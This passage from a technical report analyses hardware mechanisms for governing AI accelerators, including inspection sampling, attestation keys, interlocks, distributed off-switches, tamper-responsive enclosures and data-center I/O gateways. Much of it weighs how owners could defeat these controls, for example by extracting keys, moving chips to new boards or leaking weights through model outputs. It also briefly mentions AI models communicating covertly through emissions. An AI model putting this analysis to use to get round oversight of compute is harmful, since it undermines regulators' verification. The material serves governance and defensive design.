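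*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With 1% of the chips altered and a sample of 300, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The required sample depends on the fraction of chips altered but hardly on the size of the data center, so 300 checks work nearly as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. If an owner alters only 100 bridge devices out of 100,000 accelerators, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

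The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they recognize only half, the 95% falls to 78%, and they need about 600 checks to restore it. The formula also assumes that the operator shows inspectors the chips they asked for and that the list includes every chip, since undeclared smuggled chips can't appear in the sample.

For a covert attacker, the expected cost becomes

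*F* + *c* × *n* + *P* × *L*

where *L* is what the attacker loses if caught, such as access to future chips. In the illustrative example, altering 100 chips with no extra protection costs $5.01 million. If those are 1% of the owner's chips, 300 are inspected, and discovery would cost the owner $500 million, the expected cost rises to about $480 million. Inspection adds far more than either of the designer's improvements, which would have brought the cost to $25 million at most.

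For an open attacker, *L* is close to zero and the extra term disappears. Such an attacker can also refuse to admit the inspectors. Other governments would then know that something was wrong, but the altered chips would keep running.

Physical inspection also does little against many class breaks. A chip running on a forged license may look identical to a properly licensed one, because nobody has tampered with it. To detect the forgery, inspectors would need to compare the licenses each chip has used with the issuer's records. This would work only if the chip kept a reliable record and the attacker hadn't altered the issuer's records.

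### Stolen attestation keys and revocation

An attacker can use a stolen device key to make any number of false claims, but only about the chip it belongs to. An owner who must account for 10,000 accelerators would need 10,000 keys to make false claims about all of them.

One key can cover many machines if the verifier checks only that a machine is genuine, not which machine it is. Chuang and colleagues, academic researchers who exposed hosts' attestation keys in 2025, found that a key from a single fully updated machine was enough to sign any report they liked. An attacker could then use that key to certify many unprotected machines. Random inspection probably wouldn't find the machine the key came from, because if the attacker opened one machine out of 10,000, a sample of 300 would include it only 3% of the time.

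Verifiers can reduce the damage by tracking chip identities. They could reject any key that isn't on a list of known chips, and investigate any key whose reports add up to more computing than a single chip can do. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services have started to accept only processors known to be in physically secure places, or to check that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. These location checks help much less when the suspect owns the building.

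Revocation ends the false claims because verifiers stop trusting the key, but somebody has to discover the theft first. ENISA gives the example of a smartcard with its own keys. The operator deactivates the card within days of a report that it is missing, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card contains a key for the whole system, an attack can be worthwhile even if it takes a year. An accelerator's owner won't report that they extracted a key themselves, so the regulator can't count on a response within days.

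Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, and that someone investigate when the signals stop. This works if tampering destroys the key needed to send the signals, but an attacker who copies the key intact can keep sending them.

Revocation also works much better for claims than for limits. A verifier can reject a stolen device key without contacting the chip. But if somebody steals the license issuer's key, the chips have to be told to stop accepting it, and an owner can block that instruction just like an "off" command. If the issuer's public key is built into the circuit, no instruction can replace it.

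## How do the placement of the logic and the size of the enclosure change what is exposed?

The effort and money needed to defeat each additional chip depend largely on where the governance logic sits and what surrounds it. Logic inside the accelerator die is hard for both attackers and auditors to reach, and the chipmaker has to design it in years ahead. A plug-in card takes much less time to add, but an owner can remove it just as quickly.

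### What each place can observe

Petrie and Aarne compare several components that could run governance rules. A measurement is more trustworthy if the component that applies the rule also makes the measurement, because an attacker may control a separate component that sends it or the wiring between the two.

| Place | What it can observe | What it could stop | Outside signals it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
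| Existing processors on the die | Nearly everything on the chip | The whole accelerator | Power, clock and the chipmaker's signed firmware |
| Separate guarantee processor | Whatever its connections supply | The accelerator, if the accelerator cannot run without it | Readings from the accelerator and the wiring that carries them |
| Memory stack | Data and instructions moving to and from memory | Access to memory, and so most computing | The time, and messages from other chips |
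| Network card | Traffic to and from other servers | That traffic | Memory readings that other components pass on |
| Plug-in management module | Power use and other board readings | Power to the machine | Nearly all its readings |

Governance logic can monitor the most chip activity when it runs on the small processors already on the die. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each GPU, including the GSP, which can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A firmware update could add governance rules to these processors, but a rival government would find it hard to trust the result because their designs are secret.

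Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have a reliable clock, a random number generator, and enough computing power to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. It could then recompute random samples of the accelerator's work and compare the results. The processor can sit on the accelerator die, on a chiplet (a separate small die in the same package), or on a plug-in card. A plug-in card has to read the accelerator's memory through several other components, and an attacker who controls one of them may be able to falsify the data the card receives.

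A less obvious place for the logic is underneath the memory stack. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a chiplet there, which would observe memory traffic directly. It could take snapshots, record the accelerator's instructions and check random parts of a claimed workload. Today's memory stacks have little or no programmable logic, although Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add some to make computing more efficient.

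A network card is well placed to monitor jobs that span many servers. Amazon already uses its Nitro cards as a security boundary to isolate virtual machines. But traffic between accelerators over NVLink does not pass through the network card, so a card would miss much of what happens inside a server or a 72-accelerator rack.

The management module is the easiest to replace. A recent standard, the Data Center Secure Control Module, puts management and security functions on a removable card, so an operator can change them without replacing the motherboard. The module can read the board's power use, but it is off the main data path, which makes its readings easier to falsify. An owner could also put the original module back, unless the accelerator were designed to run only with the governed one.

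Power use is harder to falsify than most readings because falsifying it requires physical changes to the machine. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures it at high resolution. Power readings can help identify types of workload and check other readings, but they reveal much less than the contents of memory.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that told AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using ordinary Nvidia performance counters read once per second. This result holds only if the counter readings are genuine, and anyone with enough control of the host software can return false ones. The proposed remedy has three parts: a protected way to read the counters, signed and fresh reports, and secure boot for the monitoring software. An attacker who controls any one of these can defeat the check, so each is a minimal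 cut set.

The accuracy is high enough for guiding inspectors on where to look, but not for shutting down chips automatically. If the error rate were the same in normal use, checking 10,000 accelerators once each would produce about 180 wrong results.

### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne propose to solve the problem of unreliable readings with an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter the accelerator. The guarantee processor can inspect everything that arrives and block it. Results leave by the same route, and the interlock can encrypt them so that only approved accelerators can read them.

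An interlock removes the accelerator's own firmware from some of the minimal cut sets. For example, a rule might limit how much data an accelerator may exchange with others. If the guarantee processor relied on the accelerator's count, an attacker who controlled the accelerator's firmware could make it report a lower number. With an interlock, the guarantee processor counts the data itself, so a false report doesn't help the attacker. The accelerator can be treated as a black box, so it would also be easier to add the interlock to a new chip without learning the chipmaker's secrets.

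An interlock still has two large gaps. It monitors only what crosses the boundary, but an accelerator can do a lot of work on data it already holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could also read the accelerator's memory, but it would then depend partly on the accelerator's internals again. The interlock also has to be the only path to the accelerator. An attacker who adds a connection behind the interlock can avoid it entirely, so the enclosure has to surround the interlock, the accelerator and the wiring between them.

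The speed at which an interlock must process data limits where it can be placed. On an H100, an interlock between the die and its memory would have to handle 23 times as much data as one on the host link. A simpler version would only read a buffer that the data passes through and leave the encryption to other hardware. Ansari considers how much performance would be lost an open engineering question. He also points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to harden physically but is a single point of failure.

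An outside company might be able to build an interlock without the chipmaker's help by replacing the network card. But the card isn't the only path into an accelerator, because the host and NVLink have their own connections. This approach works better if the enclosure surrounds the whole server, including the host, and every outside connection runs through the governed card. Cloud companies would still have to replace their own network hardware and cluster software, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly.

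The job gate that El-Hadedy tested in 2026 resembles a small interlock because it held each job until it had verified an approval. It ran on configurable hardware at a tiny fraction of a modern accelerator's speed, so the test supports the logic of the design but provides little evidence about the overhead at NVLink speeds.

### Thousands of off-switches

Petrie's embedded off-switch, from September 2025, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the die instead of relying on one processor. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a circuit that sends data left or right according to the first bit of its address. If that circuit stops, data no longer reaches the right place and the computation fails.

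Each block runs its own small version of the random-number licensing scheme and stops the logic it controls when its allowance runs out. Another processor on the chip can collect the numbers and deliver the licenses, but it doesn't have to be trustworthy, because each block checks its own license.

The blocks are small. Engineers have built compact signature-checking circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. A random number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would use this share of an H100's 80 billion transistors:

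10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The designer can put the security transistors directly beside the logic they control, so that altering one risks damaging the other. An advanced die also has features too small for most common circuit-editing tools to resolve.

Suppose an attacker with physical access alters the blocks one at a time, and each attempt has a 99.9% chance of defeating the block without damaging the chip. If the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 is

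0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.00005

or about one chip in 22,000. At $30,000 per accelerator, the attacker would ruin about $660 million worth of hardware for each chip unlocked.

This result is very sensitive to the attacker's skill. Petrie also writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block, and in another that defeating the majority would be necessary. That makes a large difference:

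| Chance of defeating each block | Chance of defeating all 10,000 | Chance of defeating a chosen 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 37% | 61% |
| 99.999% | 90% | 95% |

Reducing the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would make a hopeless attack practical. Nobody outside the chipmakers can say which row is realistic, because no public prototype exists to test. Even in the middle row, the attacker must make 10,000 successful alterations on every chip, which may be a bigger obstacle than the ruined chips.

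The same arithmetic applies to accidental failures. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, and any failure disabled the chip, about 1% of honest customers' chips would stop working. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the methods chipmakers already use for other circuits to reduce the risk.

### When the blocks fail together

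Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical alterations made one at a time, but not for any attack on something the blocks share.

If all the blocks have the same design, a flaw in how they check licenses could defeat every block at once. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker finds such a flaw. The overall chance of success is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>

When *q* is 1%, the result is about 1%, more than 200 times the figure for independent blocks. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared flaw, and adding another 10,000 identical blocks would hardly change that risk.

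A shared license key has the same effect, because one stolen key would satisfy every block. Ungated paths are also a weakness, because an owner who can rewrite the workload to use only those paths needs to control only the software, no matter how many blocks the chip has elsewhere.

Petrie's main defense against flaws shared across blocks is to mix several block designs on each chip. Some could use different signature algorithms, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random number generator with a permanent counter, or use secret keys instead of public ones.

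In one variant that uses no cryptography, the issuer and the block both hold the same 10,000 secret bits, and each license must supply the 50 bits that the block specifies. An attacker who recorded about 100 licenses would have up to half of the secret bits. They would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which takes roughly 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) attempts, or about a year with a one-second delay after each.

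Mixing designs helps, but the chip's strength then depends on the blocks that a flaw leaves intact. If a flaw defeats 8,000 of the 10,000 blocks, and an attacker has a 99.9% chance of physically defeating each of the other 2,000, the chance of defeating them all is 14%. Keeping the original odds would require 10,000 blocks of *each* design, which would still use only a few percent of an H100's transistors.

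The blocks also have no information about the workload, so they can stop an unlicensed chip but can't show a regulator what a licensed one is doing. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular model weights or keep records of the chip's activity. Auditing may be harder than for a guarantee processor, because an auditor must examine the whole die's layout to confirm that no path avoids the blocks, and chipmakers guard that layout closely.

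Ansari adds that distributed blocks have no single tamper-proof boundary around them. An enclosure around the package would provide that boundary, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the possible defenses.

### Package, board, server or rack

A larger enclosure leaves fewer components outside and has less data crossing its wall, but it puts more accelerators at risk if somebody opens it.

| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Main components left outside | What must cross the wall | Average time between failures inside |
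|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | Power circuits, firmware memory, host, network card | Power, 1.2 kW of heat, all links to the host and other accelerators | 5.7 years |
| Board with one accelerator | 1 | Host, management controller, network card | Much the same, but not the wiring to the firmware memory or power circuits | 5.7 years |
| Server | 8 | Switches and other servers | Power, 9.6 kW of heat, network cables | 8.6 months |
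| Rack | 72 | Other racks and the building's network | Power, 86 kW of heat, network cables | 29 days |

The heat figures use the 1,200 watts that Petrie and Aarne give for Nvidia's B200 and count only the accelerators. The failure times assume one failure for every 50,000 hours of accelerator use, the rate in Meta's Llama training run.

Heat is a serious problem for the smallest enclosures. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, the coolant or the heat must pass through the wall. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with metal-coated foam to block any straight path inside. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape.

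Liquid cooling is easier to combine with a sealed wall than air cooling is. The liquid inside can circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a separate loop at the boundary, so no tube has to run from the outside to the chip. Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks already need liquid cooling at their intended density, so in this respect they are better suited to enclosure than air-cooled servers.

An enclosure that holds more chips must also cost more to defeat. As calculated earlier, keeping 10,000 chips out of reach of a $1 billion project requires a cost of $100,000 per chip. Defeating an enclosure must therefore cost $100,000 if it holds one accelerator, $800,000 if it holds a server of eight, and $7.2 million if it holds a rack of 72. A rack has room for more sensors and thicker walls, but it also has more surface and more openings to protect.

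Electromagnetic emissions can cross a wall even if no cable does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires systems that handle the most sensitive model weights to be kept in shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. The shielding is meant to stop spies from picking up emissions and AI models from using them to communicate covertly. It doesn't by itself detect someone opening the door, so a governance enclosure would also need tamper protection.

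### Repairs

A server that fails every nine months is awkward to seal for life, and a rack is much harder to seal because it would fail about every month at Meta's rate, or about 38 times over three years. Many of these failures would not require a new accelerator, though. If one in ten permanently disabled an accelerator, the rack would lose about four of its 72 over the three years, which a few spares could cover.

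Petrie and Aarne note that spares are easier to use in Nvidia's racks, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where they connect in a grid. A failed chip in a grid leaves a gap in the network. Other parts, such as power supplies and pumps, also wear out, so a designer would want to keep as many of them as possible outside the enclosure.

For smuggled chips, making repair difficult may be an advantage. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, found about a dozen small companies in China repairing advanced accelerators, mostly H100s. One repaired up to 500 a month and another up to 200, including work on circuit boards and memory. Industry sources said a GPU generally runs two to five years before it needs repair.

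An enclosure that disabled the accelerator when an unauthorized repair shop opened it would shorten the useful life of smuggled chips. It would do the same to an honest owner's chips unless the manufacturer or regulator provided authorized repair, and attackers could then also target whoever can authorize an opening.

### Chips moved to new boards

A control on the circuit board protects an accelerator only while the chip stays on that board. Factories in China have shown that they can move gaming chips to other boards in large numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* relays a *Financial Times* report in which a factory manager described taking apart more than 4,000 cards in one month. Workers reportedly moved the processors and memory chips to new boards for AI servers.

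More recent accounts describe the same business with newer chips. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* describes an automated line that transfers processors and memory to custom boards. In October 2026, Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* summarized another Tom's Hardware report, which estimated that factories convert thousands of cards a day. The estimate is based on leaked footage and could be far off, but several outlets describe the same basic practice.

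The evidence for data-center accelerators is weaker. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) reports that independent shops in China salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. The Reuters story describes repairs to H100 boards, not transfers of chips to new boards. Unlike the H100, gaming chips have their memory outside the package. An H100 package also needs a board with much more demanding power and data connections.

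Repair prices roughly indicate what skilled work on these boards costs. One company in the Reuters story charged $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. Moving an H100 to a custom board could cost considerably more, but it would have to cost dozens of times as much as a repair to reach the $100,000 per chip in the earlier example.

A smuggler doesn't always need to take components out of a server. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) describes a server that Gigabyte said it had shipped to Malaysia. When a complete server changes hands, its board-level controls go with it. Those controls would probably help against smugglers who rely on finding ready-made servers, but a determined owner might alter the board.

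The designer can address this by making the die work only with a specific governance component on the board. The die would hold the component's public key and require a fresh signature from it before starting, so moving the chip to a board without that component would gain nothing. If a chip is already on sale without such a check, the owner can avoid a guarantee processor later added to the board by moving the chip to another board.

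### Tamper evidence and tamper response

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the opening and acts, for example by erasing keys or disabling the accelerator.

Tamper evidence mainly addresses forged claims. If an owner opens an enclosure to copy a device key, an inspector can later see the damage and stop trusting that chip's reports. Seals and continuous video could provide this evidence fairly cheaply, without a battery or a destructive mechanism. Some Cold War seals could be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think an owner would have trouble defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without getting caught.

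Tamper response is necessary when a limit must hold even against an owner who no longer cares about inspections. The response must disable the accelerator before the attacker disables the limit, so erasing the device key is enough only if the chip needs that key to run.

Designers can make a chip depend on its enclosure by deriving a decryption key from the enclosure. A physically unclonable function turns small manufacturing differences, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall, into the key. Damaging the mesh changes the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs. This requires no battery, but the decrypted firmware is the same for many chips, so an attacker who obtained one copy, perhaps from an employee of the chipmaker, might be able to run them all. Deriving the key can also take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds.

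Active sensors monitor the wall for changes and can also detect abnormal temperature, voltage or radiation. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for circuit boards, in which a battery-backed circuit continuously checks a protective cover. They note that the disadvantages of this arrangement have often hindered its adoption.

Permanent disablement could use excess voltage, one-time switches built into the die, or a material that destroys the chip with heat. Built-in switches require the chipmaker's help, while the voltage method could be added to existing designs. A talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, demonstrated a destructive mechanism in a modified GPU heatsink and argued that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee than erasing its secrets. The demonstration is some evidence that the destruction itself works, but it doesn't show that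 sensors can reliably distinguish an attack from a dropped server.

False alarms could be expensive because each one would destroy every accelerator in the enclosure. If 100,000 accelerators were enclosed individually and one enclosure in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, owners would lose 100 accelerators annually, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 accelerators and had the same false-alarm rate, the average loss would be similar, but each false alarm would destroy 72 accelerators at once. Inspectors might accept a higher rate from seals, since a false alarm there would lead to a visit rather than destroy a chip.

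Secure enclosures already exist for much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. None of the four has to dissipate nearly as much heat as an AI accelerator. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring post, jonathan h describes its product as preventing even nanometer-scale changes to chips, but this is the company's own description, not a test result.

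### A wall around the data center

The largest enclosure is the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every connection between a data center and the outside world. The gateway removes places where messages could hide in network headers and timing, hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later pick some of the hashes and require the owner to produce the matching data and rerun the work in a separate secure facility.

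This design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters copy the light in a cable without being able to alter the original signal, so each side can check what the other's equipment sends. Cankaya and colleagues chose this design partly because a survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a capable adversary hasn't altered a chip during design or manufacture.

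The gateway also needs no changes to the accelerators, so it could cover chips already in use. The team estimates that the hard drives needed to store a year of traffic from 100,000 Hopper accelerators would cost at most about €22.5 million. Nobody has built a demonstration device yet, but the team estimates that a small group of engineers could do so in a few months.

It makes the results of a forbidden computation hard to take out of the building unnoticed, but does not stop the computation itself. An owner could still get data out by hiding it in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster could leak tens of megabits per second this way. At 30 megabits per second, leaking a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take two and a half days. Rerunning the model exactly would expose the altered answers, but slight randomness in AI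 hardware makes exact reruns difficult.

The enclosure around the building also has to be complete. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that network taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. One hidden radio or cable could be enough to bypass the taps, and a breach at this scale could expose 100,000 accelerators instead of 72.

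RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter facility, with devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks operators could build one with proven technology, but the limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would make it unsuitable for most commercial work. The facility is meant to protect models from outsiders, so a regulator who suspects the operator would also have to control who maintains the one-way links.

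### The time to deployment

Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development, counting from when the chipmaker starts work. Adding the hardware to leading designs would take one to four years, and the new generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old one uncompetitive. If the chipmaker started in December 2026, displacement would be complete between August 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if sales of new chips grew more slowly than in the past.

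*SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a practical reason for the delay. Buyers must specify features such as a root of trust, encrypted links and tamper protection before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A regulator who waits until a chip is on sale can only ask for a firmware change or an external addition.

Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but integrated hardware can no longer meet that date. Retrofitted network cards, management modules and rack enclosures could be ready sooner but would leave more wiring and components within the owner's reach. Ansari would use existing counters for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate, and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

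Owners also have to accept the cost. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% typically, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with strong support from their leaders. On a $30,000 accelerator, that allows $300 to $600 for a voluntary mechanism and $6,000 for one that governments and companies strongly support.
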